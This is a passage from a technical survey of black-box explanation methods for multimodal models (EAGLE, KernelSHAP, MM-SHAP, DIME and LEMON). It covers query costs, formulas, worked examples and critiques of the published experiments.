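In a separate test, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reach the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500. D-efficiency measures how far the uncertainty in the weights has shrunk. This result was expected, because D-efficiency depends only on $V$, which EAGLE's rule is designed to shrink. Better evidence is that EAGLE matched BayesLIME with 60 to 240 queries on a measure of whether the signs and ranks of the weights stay the same between runs.

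Fel and colleagues tested deletion faithfulness directly. Chugh and colleagues report neither a deletion score nor surrogate fidelity, so their experiments show that EAGLE's explanations are more repeatable than LIME's, but not whether they are more faithful.

### Parallel and adaptive queries

The Sobol method fixes every mask before the first query, so all 3,936 queries can run in parallel if the hardware or the provider allows it. EAGLE as published needs 50 successive rounds, one for the initial masks and 49 for the batches that follow. If a remote model takes two seconds to answer, EAGLE takes 100 seconds, while the Sobol method takes about two seconds with all its queries in parallel but costs nearly eight times as much.

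EAGLE could choose all its masks before querying the model, because the formula for $V$ contains the masks but not the model's outputs, as Chugh and colleagues note in their proof. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, with a linear surrogate and fixed noise, such criteria give a design that could be fixed before collecting any data. Given the same candidates, EAGLE would choose the same 500 masks for any black box, so a user could compute them all first and submit them together.

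This would also help with a weakness that Chugh, Prasad and Shah acknowledge in *EAGLE*, their plain-language account of the method. The 10 best candidates in a batch may be nearly identical, making most of them redundant. A program could update $V$ after choosing each mask, before making any query, so that the next choice takes the previous one into account.

Selecting masks takes time even when it saves queries. On COMPAS, where the black box is a fast random forest, LIME took 0.113 seconds to produce an explanation using 500 queries, EAGLE took 8.16 and BayesLIME took 14.56. Even with 50 queries, EAGLE took 0.651 seconds, almost six times as long as LIME with 500. The extra computation is worthwhile only if each query is slow or expensive.

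The choice of masks depends on earlier outputs only if the surrogate learns from those outputs which masks resemble each other. ShaplEIG does this with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the output for an untried mask from the outputs for similar ones. After each query, ShaplEIG re-estimates how much each unit affects that similarity and uses the result to choose the next mask, so the queries must run one after another. For problems with more than 16 units, Rundel and colleagues re-estimate less often to save computation.

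Rundel and colleagues used ShaplEIG to estimate Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over all combinations of the other units, and compared the estimates with exact values. The tests included image classifiers, with images divided into 9 to 16 regions, few enough to score every possible mask. With up to 512 queries, ShaplEIG was almost always at least as accurate as established methods. Querying the mask with the most uncertain prediction often did worse than choosing masks at random. EAGLE's rule adds a closeness weight to that strategy, so this result is a reason for caution about EAGLE, though it comes from a different kind of surrogate. The study did not measure deletion faithfulness either.

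## MM-SHAP: Shapley values for models of images and text

Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP to measure what share of a prediction comes from the text and what share from the image. It estimates a Shapley value for every word and image patch, then sums their absolute values within each modality.

### The Shapley value of a unit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In masking, the units are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Imagine removing every unit, then restoring them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is the change in output when unit $i$ comes back, averaged over all possible orders:

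$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{S}\frac{f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)}{\binom{K-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of units, $S$ runs over every set of units that excludes $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ are visible. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as $S$, so each size has the same total weight.

In the umbrella example, whichever of the two patches is unmasked first raises the probability of "red" from 0.20 to 0.90, and the other adds nothing. Each patch comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.35. The output for the fully masked input plus the Shapley values always equals the original output, here 0.20 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.90.

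LIME also gave each patch 0.35, but LIME and Shapley values differ when more units interact. In Garreau and Mardaoui's example, a bright shape is spread over four superpixels, and the output is 1 only if all four are visible. The last superpixel restored gets all the credit, and each is last in a quarter of the orders, so each Shapley value is 1/4. LIME's weights are about 1/8.

Changing the model's output on any one of the $2^K$ masks changes the formula's result, so an exact calculation for an arbitrary black box requires all $2^K$ outputs.

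### KernelSHAP as LIME with different weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear fit can produce Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits the same additive surrogate as LIME but drops the penalty on complicated surrogates and weights each mask by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{K-1}{\binom{K}{|z|}\,|z|\,(K-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of units the mask keeps. The weight is infinite for the mask that keeps everything and the mask that keeps nothing. In practice, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, these two become hard constraints, so the surrogate has to match the black box exactly on both. Fitted to all the masks, the surrogate's weights are exactly the Shapley values.

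LIME gives a mask steadily less weight as it removes more units. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to masks that remove very few or nearly all of the units and the least to those that remove about half, because a single unit's effect is easiest to see when almost all the others are present or absent. With 21 units, KernelSHAP gives a mask that removes one unit about 92,000 times the weight of one that removes ten. Under LIME's default settings, the ratio is about two.

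KernelSHAP usually draws masks with probabilities proportional to these weights. With 21 units, about 28% of the masks drawn this way remove three units or fewer, compared with fewer than one in 1,300 of the masks drawn by LIME's image software. KernelSHAP therefore gets much more information about the small removals at the start of a deletion curve.

The constraints also change where the surrogate's errors occur. In the example with two umbrella patches, LIME's predictions were off by 0.175 for every combination of present and removed patches. The Shapley surrogate is exact when both patches are present or both are removed, but when only one is missing, it predicts 0.55 instead of the true probability of 0.90.

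Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is that no other additive surrogate has three properties they consider desirable. The scores and the intercept add up to the output. A unit that was already absent scores zero. If the model changes so that a unit's effect rises or stays the same in every combination of the other units, its score does not fall. These properties do not guarantee a good deletion score. In the four-unit model $3AC + B + 0.5D$, the Shapley values are 1.5 for A and C, 1 for B and 0.5 for D. These equal the weights from the earlier linear fit, so the AOPC is again 3.625, below the best possible value of 4.0.

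Lundberg and Lee ran a small test similar to deletion. They explained a handwritten-digit classifier with KernelSHAP and LIME, using 50,000 samples for each, and erased 20% of the pixels to turn an 8 into a 3. Over 20 images, explanations closer to the true Shapley values shifted the classifier's output more. This is encouraging, but 20 images of digits are weak evidence, and few users could run 50,000 queries per explanation.

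### How many queries KernelSHAP needs

As with LIME, a few well-chosen queries recover the weights exactly if the black box is additive, as *Shapley Values* (2025) notes.

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, gave a guarantee for the general case. A mask's leverage score measures how much the regression depends on that mask. They proved that here it depends only on how many units the mask keeps, which makes sampling easy: pick a number of units to keep, with every number from 1 to $K-1$ equally likely, then pick a random set of that size. **The number of queries their method needs grows roughly as $K \log K$, whereas exact computation needs $2^K$.** More precisely, with

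$$O\left(K\log\frac{K}{\delta} + \frac{K}{\epsilon\delta}\right)$$

queries, the surrogate's squared error is at most $1+\epsilon$ times that of the true Shapley values, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The estimated values $\tilde{\phi}$ then satisfy

$$\|\tilde{\phi}-\phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ measures how badly even the exact Shapley surrogate fits the black box. It is zero for an additive model and grows as interactions account for more of the output. In their experiments, a larger $\gamma$ also meant larger errors in practice.

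Later analyses disagree about how much of the improvement comes from leverage scores. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sufficient sample sizes that grow as $K\log^4 K$ for KernelSHAP and $K\log^2 K$ for Musco and Witter's method. *Adalina* (2026) finds the same rate, $K\log K$, for unbiased versions of both, and proposes another estimator whose rate has no logarithmic factor.

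These results describe how the number of queries grows and are of little help in choosing a number. For 40 units and outputs between 0 and 1, the bound in *Adalina* for unbiased KernelSHAP guarantees a total error below 0.1 with 95% probability after about 435,000 queries. Practitioners typically use far fewer. The documentation for RAPIDS, a data science library, gives a default of $2K + 2048$, or 2,128 queries for 40 units.

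Musco and Witter tested their method on tree models for eight tabular datasets, because exact Shapley values are easy to compute for trees. On average, their method had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software. On a dataset about communities, with ten queries per feature, the relative squared error averaged 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for theirs. An error of 0.118 means the estimates were typically off by about a third of the overall size of the values.

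Much of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling, which follows each mask with its opposite, so every unit is present in exactly half the masks. In Musco and Witter's tests, this cut the error by a factor of about four or more for the same number of queries. A more flexible surrogate can reduce the error further. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), a tree-based method sometimes beat Musco and Witter's by several orders of magnitude, but only with enough queries for the trees to fit the black box well.

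### From Shapley values to a share for each modality

Earlier researchers measured a model's reliance on images by deleting or swapping the image and recording how far accuracy fell. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this fails when the task is to judge whether a caption matches an image. If the picture shows a dog and the caption describes a cat, a model that compares the two will correctly answer "no match", and it will probably give the same answer with the image deleted. Its accuracy stays the same, so by this measure the image did not matter.

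MM-SHAP uses the model's output instead of its accuracy. It puts text tokens and image patches in one list and masks them together, so a single mask may hide three words and five patches. It replaces hidden words with mask tokens and turns hidden patches black. When the text is longer, it splits the image into more, smaller patches so that both modalities have similar numbers of units. A typical caption and its image together have about 40 units, so the rule of $2p+1$ masks for $p$ units gives 81 queries.

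It then adds up the absolute Shapley values in each modality and divides by the total:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative contributions from canceling out. If one word raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the model used the text, but the signed values would add up to zero.

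Parcalabescu and Frank tested CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF. ALBEF is a 2021 model that has separate encoders like CLIP's, followed by cross-modal layers. They used 1,500 photographs from MSCOCO, first with the right captions and then with random ones. The ALBEF shares below are for a version trained further to retrieve images.

| Model | Text share, matching caption | Text share, random caption | Time per explanation |
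|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% | 3 seconds |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% | 15 seconds |
| ALBEF | 63.4% | 54.3% | 2 seconds |

When captions match their images, CLIP relies almost equally on the image and the text, LXMERT relies more on the image, and ALBEF relies more on the text. But LXMERT's text share rises by 27 points when the captions are wrong, so a share depends on the kind of input as well as the model.

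The times are for the same graphics card and the same rule for setting the number of queries. With 81 queries, CLIP takes about 0.04 seconds per query and LXMERT about 0.19. LXMERT is slower because a separate convolutional network has to extract the image's features again for every mask. Parcalabescu and Frank could have masked the extracted features instead, but each region's features may contain information about its neighbours, so this might not fully hide a region. The number of queries therefore predicts running time only for a given model.

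Not every experiment seems to follow the 81-query rule. As a baseline for LEMON, MM-SHAP apparently made nearly 12 times as many forward calls on CLIP.

### Why 81 queries may suffice for an average but not for one explanation

The text share varied between image-text pairs with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The average over 1,500 pairs therefore has a standard error of only 0.3 points, so chance can't explain the gap of almost 15 points between CLIP and LXMERT. For a single pair, though, the spread is nearly as large as that gap. The spread combines real differences between pairs with errors from the small number of masks, and the published standard deviation doesn't separate the two.

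A sample of $2p+1$ masks can be more accurate than its size suggests if the masks follow a particular pattern. The documentation for SHAP, Lundberg's software library, describes a method that picks a random order, removes the units one by one until none are left, then restores them in the same order. ModelOriented, a group that publishes explanation software, counts $2p+1$ queries for one pass. If two units interact, the pass measures each unit's effect once with the other present and once with it absent. Averaging the two effects gives each unit exactly half of the interaction, as the Shapley value does. One pass therefore gives exact Shapley values for any model whose interactions involve at most two units.

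Parcalabescu and Frank describe their masks only as a random sample. Their released code is a modified version of the SHAP library, and the number of queries matches, so MM-SHAP may well use this method.

The guarantee does not hold for larger interactions. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two particular patches and two particular words are all visible. Each of the four has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the text share is 50%. In a single pass, removing the first of these units lowers the output to 0 and restoring the last brings it back to 1, while removing or restoring the two in between changes nothing. The first and last units therefore get 1/2 each. The text share is 0% if both are patches, which happens in one order out of six, and 100% if both are words. The average over many passes is still 50%, but each single-pass explanation gives zero to two units that the prediction depends on.

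Parcalabescu and Frank rely on this averaging when they argue that more masks are unnecessary for a whole dataset. They used ten times as many for the individual examples they illustrate. Their argument works for signed Shapley values, whose errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but it is weaker for shares, because taking absolute values turns errors in both directions into positive amounts.

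For example, suppose an input has 20 words and 20 patches, and the true Shapley values are 0.6 for one word and zero for everything else, so the text share should be 100%. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the absolute errors average 0.008, and the 20 patches together contribute 0.16. The estimated text share is then about 82%, and averaging over more such inputs does not correct this. When both modalities have similar numbers of units, these errors pull every share towards 50%. CLIP may therefore be less balanced than it looks, and LXMERT's true text share on matching captions may be even lower than 35.5%. Rerunning a few hundred pairs with ten times as many masks would show how large the effect is.

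A user who needs one reliable explanation can choose when to stop sampling based on the sampling error. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) gives a procedure that estimates the standard error of each Shapley value as it samples, and stops when the largest standard error is a small enough fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. Inputs with strong interactions then get more queries than simple ones.

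### What a high text share means

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, later applied MM-SHAP to four models that write their answers, three of them based on LLaVA. Each input unit gets a Shapley value for every token of the answer, and the method then rescales and averages these values. On questions about photographs, the text shares ranged from 85% to 97%. Parcalabescu and Frank used only 100 examples per dataset because of the computation involved. A related measure, which compares the Shapley values for a model's answer with those for its own explanation of that answer, took about 25 minutes per example on some of the models.

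A high text share shows that the output is sensitive to the text, but the same experiments suggest that these models also use the image. When asked which of two captions described a photograph, one LLaVA model chose correctly in all 100 cases with a text share of 96%. It could hardly have done this without the image. Hiding words from a question can make it unclear what the model has to answer, which may change the output more than hiding any one patch of the image.

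Audio models give a similar result. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) divided each recording into as many segments as there were text tokens and ran ten passes per explanation, which takes about 4,000 queries for 100 tokens and 100 segments. Qwen-Audio answered 44% of multiple-choice questions about music correctly with an audio share of 23%, while MU-LLaMA answered 30% correctly with an audio share of 50%. When Qwen-Audio identified a bell, the segments with positive values often coincided with the sound of the bell, so the model had used the recording despite the low audio share.

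Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, object that MM-SHAP discards the sign of each Shapley value. A model that calls a green banana yellow may be following the usual association between "banana" and "yellow", and an unsigned share doesn't show whether the image supported or opposed that answer. Their score measures how far each unit moves the output towards the answer the model would give from the text alone. They ranked predictions from nine models by this score on a benchmark that tests for reliance on language. Accuracy was 96% in the lowest tenth and 15% in the highest. MM-SHAP's text share had almost no correlation with accuracy in Parcalabescu and Frank's original tests, although those used different models and data.

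Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also trained a network that predicts the Shapley values 187 times as fast as KernelSHAP. The network takes the model's internal activations as input, so someone with only black-box access can't use it.

Keeping the signs would still not reveal interactions. In the model $3AC + B + 0.5D$, where A and B are image units and C and D are text units, the Shapley values add up to 2.5 for the image and 2 for the text, a text share of 44%. The model $1.5A + 1.5C + B + 0.5D$ has the same Shapley values, but its image and text contribute independently. Some Shapley-based methods distinguish such models by scoring pairs of units, which takes more queries.

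## DIME: separating each modality's own effect from interactions

Unlike Shapley values, DIME (Disentangled Multimodal Explanations; Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) can distinguish the model $3AC + B + 0.5D$ from its additive counterpart. It splits a model's output into unimodal contributions, which come from each modality regardless of what the other contains, and multimodal interactions, which come from the particular combination of the two. It then explains each part with LIME.

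### Averaging over other images and other questions

The idea for the split comes from EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), a diagnostic that Hessel and Lee introduced in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020).

Let $f(v,t)$ be the model's score for the answer "red", given photograph $v$ and question $t$. To estimate what the photograph contributes by itself, one keeps it and averages the score over $N$ different questions. To estimate what the question contributes, one keeps the question and averages over $N$ different photographs. Both averages include the model's overall average score, so the formula subtracts it once:

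$$U(v,t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(v,t_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v_i,t) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(v_i,t_j)$$

The photographs $v_i$ and questions $t_j$ come from $N$ reference examples, one of which is the example to explain. $U$ is the unimodal part, and whatever is left over is the interaction:

$$I(v,t) = f(v,t) - U(v,t)$$

Lyu and colleagues require the interaction to average to zero over all photographs for each question, and over all questions for each photograph. They prove that only one split between the unimodal part and the interaction meets these requirements. Without them, one could move any amount from the unimodal part to the interaction.

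Take two photographs and two questions, with these invented scores for "red":

| | "What colour is the umbrella?" | "How many people are there?" | Average over questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red umbrella | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over photographs | 4 | 0 | 2 |

For the red umbrella and the question about its colour, the unimodal part is 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 and the interaction is 8 − 6 = 2. For the blue umbrella and the same question, the unimodal part is 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 and the interaction is 0 − 2 = −2. The question makes "red" more likely on average, and the interaction cancels this when the umbrella is blue.

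The interaction is only 2 out of 8, even though the model needs both the red umbrella and the question about it, because the table is very small. The joint score of 8 is one of only two scores in its row and in its column, so it raises both averages. If one photograph and one question out of $N$ each score 8 together and every other pair scores 0, the interaction is $8(1-1/N)^2$, which is 7.84 for $N = 100$. But if every reference photograph showed a red umbrella and got the same scores, the interaction would be zero, because changing the photograph would never change the score. DIME's results therefore depend on the choice of reference examples, much as masking results depend on the choice of baseline.

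The interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the red umbrella with the question about people and the blue umbrella with the question about colour had each scored 4 instead of 0. The photograph and the question would then each add 4 regardless of the other, and the interaction would be zero. Converting these scores to probabilities with the logistic function gives 0.9997, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.50, which makes the interaction −0.12. Lyu and colleagues use the raw scores. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) likewise measured interactions on the logarithm of a patient's predicted risk, because taking the exponential turns sums into products.

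Most of the $N^2$ pairs are also mismatched. The table may pair a question about an umbrella with a photograph of a kitchen, and a model that has rarely seen such pairs may respond to them unpredictably. Statisticians call this extrapolation, and *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) notes that the problem remains whenever one treats related inputs as independent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives an explicit way to compute a similar split for dependent inputs, but only if they are continuous and bounded, so it does not directly apply to text questions.

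### Accuracy without interactions

EMAP replaces each of a model's predictions with its unimodal part and measures how much accuracy falls. Hessel and Lee proved that these unimodal parts are the closest additive approximation, as a function of image and text, to the model's scores in squared error over all $N^2$ pairs.

They tested LXMERT on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs that were meant to require seeing the image. Removing interactions lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5%. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4%, so the unimodal part still held useful information. These figures are averages over 15 random samples of 500 examples, and each sample requires 250,000 queries.

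The results were very different on seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet. On six of them, removing interactions from the best interactive model changed its score by at most 0.4 points. In one sentiment task, that model scored 80.9% and a linear one scored 76.1%. Almost none of this gain came from interactions between images and text, since the interactive model's unimodal part alone scored 80.7%.

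LXMERT was the best interactive model on some of these tasks. A model that mixes its modalities early can therefore rely heavily on interactions in one task and hardly at all in another, so its fusion design alone doesn't show how much it relies on them in a given task.

### Four explanations for one prediction

EMAP measures interactions over a dataset, whereas DIME is meant to identify the units that contribute to them in a single prediction. It masks one modality at a time and leaves the other intact. For both the image and the text, LIME fits one surrogate to the unimodal part and another to the interaction, which gives four explanations.

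Lyu and colleagues give the example of a photograph with a glass table, a glass bottle and a wine glass. Asked what the table is made of, LXMERT answers "glass". Ordinary LIME highlights parts of the table and the bottle. DIME's unimodal image explanation highlights all three glass objects, since each supports the answer "glass" whatever the question is. The interaction explanation highlights only the table.

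In the four-unit model, suppose word C appears in a fraction $q$ of a large set of reference questions. Keeping region A adds 3 to the output when C is present, as it is in the actual question, but only $3q$ on average over the reference questions. The unimodal explanation therefore gives A a weight of $3q$, and the interaction explanation gives it the remaining $3(1-q)$. With $q = 0.5$, both weights are 1.5. In the additive model $1.5A + 1.5C + B + 0.5D$, A has a unimodal weight of 1.5 and an interaction weight of 0, so DIME distinguishes two models that have the same Shapley values. Region B has a unimodal weight of 1 and an interaction weight of 0 in both models.

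If DIME and LIME use the same masks and an ordinary linear fit, DIME's two image explanations add up to the explanation LIME would give if it masked only the image. DIME thus divides LIME's weights between the image's own effect and its interactions, and it inherits LIME's sampling noise and sensitivity to the choice of units and baseline.

The interaction explanation also doesn't show which word a region interacts with. *MultiSHAP* (2025) estimates a score for every pair of an image patch and a word, so 20 patches and 20 words give 400 scores.

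### How many queries DIME needs

Computing the unimodal part once takes $N^2$ queries, one for each cell of the table. LIME needs this value for each of $S$ masked samples, so the direct method takes on the order of $S \times N^2$ queries. With 100 reference examples and 1,000 masked samples, that is 10 million queries to explain the image and another 10 million for the text.

Most of this computation is redundant. Masking the photograph changes only its row of the table, which has $N$ cells, one for each reference question. Lyu and colleagues therefore compute the whole table once, store it, and replace that row for each masked sample. Masking the question likewise changes only one column. Each explanation then takes on the order of $S \times N$ queries.

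| | Formula | Queries for $N = 100$, $S = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, both modalities | $2SN^2$ | 20,000,000 |
| Stored table, computed once | $N^2$ | 10,000 |
| Each explanation with the table, both modalities | $2SN$ | 200,000 |

The table cuts the number of queries per explanation by a factor of 100, but the remaining 200,000 are still 200 times what LIME's image software uses by default. At the GPT-5 prices given earlier, and with 1,000 input tokens per query, the input alone would cost 250 dollars. Using ten reference examples would reduce this to 25 dollars but make the averages noisier. A model that encodes images and text separately, as CLIP does, allows further savings.

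Computing the surrogate's weights doesn't require the table, because the cells outside the masked row stay the same for every mask and so affect only the intercept. The full table is needed only to measure the sizes of the unimodal part and the interaction.

A third modality, such as a patient's vital signs, turns the table into a cube. Filling it requires querying the model on every combination of image, text and vital signs, which takes $N^3$ queries, or one million for $N = 100$. Each masked image changes a slice of $N^2$ cells instead of a row of $N$, so 1,000 masks take 10 million queries for the image alone. The interaction is also harder to interpret because it includes three pairwise interactions and one among all three modalities. A random sample of text and vital-sign pairs could estimate the image's average with fewer queries, but separating the interactions would require further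 averages.

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *MULTIVIZ* that EMAP and DIME may not scale beyond two modalities. They instead compute how the score's sensitivity to a word changes with each part of the image, which removes purely additive effects. In one example, the method highlights the birds in a photograph for the word "birds". But it needs gradients, so it is not a black-box method.

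Measuring only the total amount of interaction takes far fewer model queries. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduced InterSHAP, which treats each modality as one unit. With two modalities, there are four masks: both present, either one alone, and neither. Swift and colleagues used these four queries per patient to study four models that predict brain tumour patients' survival from tissue images and gene activity. Interactions made up only 3.0% to 4.8% of the total, even though one of the models explicitly multiplies features of the two modalities. By their formulas, a model that outputs 8 with both modalities present and 0 otherwise would score 33%.

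InterSHAP's results can also depend on the choice of baseline. Swift and colleagues normally replaced a missing modality with the dataset's average features, but when they used zeros instead, the interaction share of one model rose from 3% to 12%. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that InterSHAP estimates on datasets of 686 and 138 examples varied too much to compare training methods reliably.

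### Tests with a known answer

Lyu and colleagues first tested DIME on artificial data for which they knew the true unimodal and interaction effects. Each example consisted of two lists of ten random numbers, one list per modality. The label depended on whether the sum of all 20 numbers (a purely unimodal effect) plus the dot product of the two lists (an interaction) was positive. The dot product multiplies each number by its counterpart in the other list and adds up the results. They trained a small neural network to 97.3% accuracy, used DIME to explain 1,000 of its predictions, and measured the correlation between the weights and the true effects.

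| Explanation | Correlation with true unimodal effect | Correlation with true interaction |
|---|---|---|
| DIME, unimodal part | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| DIME, interaction | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

DIME separated the two effects almost perfectly. LIME explained the total output fairly well but had no way to divide it into the two effects. If a number is $a$ and its counterpart is $b$, setting the number to zero removes $a$ from the sum and $ab$ from the dot product, so its total effect is $a + ab$. Across random numbers, the two terms have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so a perfect explanation of the total would correlate at about 0.71 with each. LIME's results are close to that.

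The researchers then tested real models. For 100 examples from VQA 2.0, they replaced the question with another about the same photograph and kept the answer to be explained. They used cosine distance to measure how much LXMERT's image explanations changed. This distance is 0 for weights that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. On average, the unimodal explanation changed by 0.001 and the interaction explanation by 0.808. For MDETR, another model that answers questions about images, the figures were 0.005 and 0.295 on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes.

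The unimodal explanation averages over the reference questions, so the actual question has almost no influence on its weights. The tiny change in this explanation is therefore weak evidence. The large change in the interaction explanation is more informative, since a model that ignored the question would not produce it. Neither result shows that DIME highlighted the right regions.

MDETR answers 99.7% of CLEVR's questions correctly, which is hardly possible without combining the question with the image. As expected, the five largest weights in its interaction explanations were larger, on average, than the five largest in its unimodal explanations. They were more than four times as large for images but less than twice as large for text, perhaps because the wording of a question already shows whether the answer is a number, a colour, or yes or no.

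### What people could do with the explanations

Five people with some background in machine learning judged whether each of 52 LXMERT predictions came mainly from the text, mainly from the image, mainly from interactions, or from both unimodal contributions and interactions. They used LIME's explanations first and then DIME's. With DIME's, their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.18 to 0.57, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

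Everyone saw LIME first, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same case twice. DIME's explanations are also already sorted into the categories that people had to choose from. Since nobody knew the correct category, the study shows that people agreed more, but not that they were right more often.

Liang and colleagues asked participants to predict the model's output, so their answers could be scored as right or wrong. For LXMERT, people who saw only unimodal explanations were right 55% of the time, compared with 65% for people who also saw interactions. Each group had only three people and 20 cases, and the study tested the value of showing interactions in general, not DIME in particular.

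Lyu and colleagues also used DIME to look for errors in LXMERT's reasoning. In one case, the question was about a dog's paws, but the interaction explanation highlighted a nearby cat that was also white. They counted eight cases like this, where the model found the wrong object with the right property. In other cases, the text dominated. For example, the word "car" pushed the model towards "street" even though the model could not find a street in the photograph. They report that LXMERT fully identified the relevant regions in 69 of 118 cases, but the categories in their table add up to 138, so the share could be 58% or 50%.

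None of these experiments measured deletion faithfulness. Qin and colleagues later measured it and found that DIME scored slightly higher than LEMON on both CLIP and LXMERT, but took about eight times as long on CLIP and twice as long on LXMERT.

### Models that return only an answer

DIME needs a continuous score for each possible answer. Lyu and colleagues tried it on a neural-symbolic model, which combines a neural network with explicit logical steps and returns a single answer. They gave that answer a score of 1 and all others −1, but DIME often failed to produce a meaningful explanation because masking did not change the answer. Many commercial interfaces also return only an answer, without scores. Repeating each query 20 times to estimate the scores would raise the number of queries from 200,000 to four million, and would not help if the model always gave the same answer to the same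 input.

Apart from the artificial data, Lyu and colleagues tested DIME only on images and text. They note that the method should also work on other inputs, such as recorded signals, but that people may find those explanations much harder to interpret than a highlighted region or word.

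## LEMON: one surrogate for all inputs at once

LEMON (Local Explanations via Modality-aware OptimizatioN) fits a single linear surrogate to all the modalities and needs only the input it explains, whereas DIME fits four surrogates to explain one answer about a photograph and needs many other photographs and questions to do so. Qin and colleagues describe LEMON as a multimodal extension of LIME. It masks inputs, queries the model and fits the surrogate in much the same way as LIME, but takes each unit's modality into account when it weights the masks and fits the surrogate.

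### One mask over every unit

The user first divides each modality into units. LEMON then puts all the units in one list and masks them together, as MM-SHAP does. Each mask takes one query, and the model's output helps estimate the weight of every unit (21 in the umbrella example). Adding a third modality makes the masks longer but does not multiply the number of queries the way it does in DIME.

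Masking the modalities together also changes what a weight means. In the model $3AC + B + 0.5D$, for example, A and B are image units and C and D are words. If LIME masks only the image, C is always present, so A gets a weight of 3. C likewise gets 3 if LIME masks only the text. Together, the two explanations count the interaction twice, since it adds only 3 to the output. When masks hide each unit half the time in both modalities, A and C each get 1.5. However, A's weight then describes its average effect over masked questions, many of them unintelligible, rather than its effect given the original question.

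LEMON also needs the user to supply a baseline for each modality. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of explanations for models that read documents, notes that the best combination of baselines is not obvious. Its method tries every combination of candidates and measures how much each candidate disturbs the model, averaged over the baselines for the other modalities. For LayoutLMv3, which uses a document's text, its image and the position of each piece of text, an average image generally disturbed the model less than a random one. For the positions, a vector of zeros disturbed it less than a padding token did. Three candidates for each of three modalities would give 27 combinations to test, and each test takes queries in addition to those for LEMON's 800 masks.

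### Measuring distance within each modality

Like LIME, LEMON gives more weight to masks close to the original input. Let $d_m(z)$ be the share of modality $m$'s units that mask $z$ removes. LEMON divides this share by its interquartile range over the sampled masks, $\mathrm{IQR}_m$, which is the width of the middle half of the values. It then averages over the $M$ modalities:

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{d_m(z)}{\mathrm{IQR}_m}, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

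Here $\sigma$ is the median of $D$ over the sampled masks. (The full formulas also contain tiny constants that prevent division by zero.)

Suppose the masks for the umbrella example keep each unit with probability one half. The interquartile range is then 0.125 for the 16 patches and 0.2 for the five words, and the median distance is 3.25. A mask that removes eight patches and one word has a distance of $(0.5/0.125 + 0.2/0.2)/2 = 2.5$ and a weight of 0.55.

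Because $\sigma$ is the median distance, at least half the masks have a weight of at least $e^{-1}$ (about 0.37), however many units there are. This protects LEMON from the problem Tan and colleagues found with their version of LIME's formula, where almost every mask had a negligible weight. But it also means that a mask very close to the original counts at most 2.7 times as much as one at the median distance. Such masks are also as rare with this sampling as in LIME's image software, so LEMON would learn little about the small removals at the start of a deletion curve.

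Dividing by the interquartile range inflates distances in the modality with more units, because the share of its units removed varies less from mask to mask. Hiding all 16 patches and no words gives a distance of 4.0, compared with 2.5 for hiding all five words and no patches.

Qin and colleagues offer an optional step that adjusts each modality's weight in the average. For each explanation, it tests a small set of weightings by fitting a surrogate to some of the masks and measuring its weighted $R^2$ on the others. It penalizes weightings that let a few masks dominate the fit. The step reuses recorded outputs, so it takes computation but no further queries. By default, LEMON skips it and weights the modalities equally.

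### Two penalties in one fit

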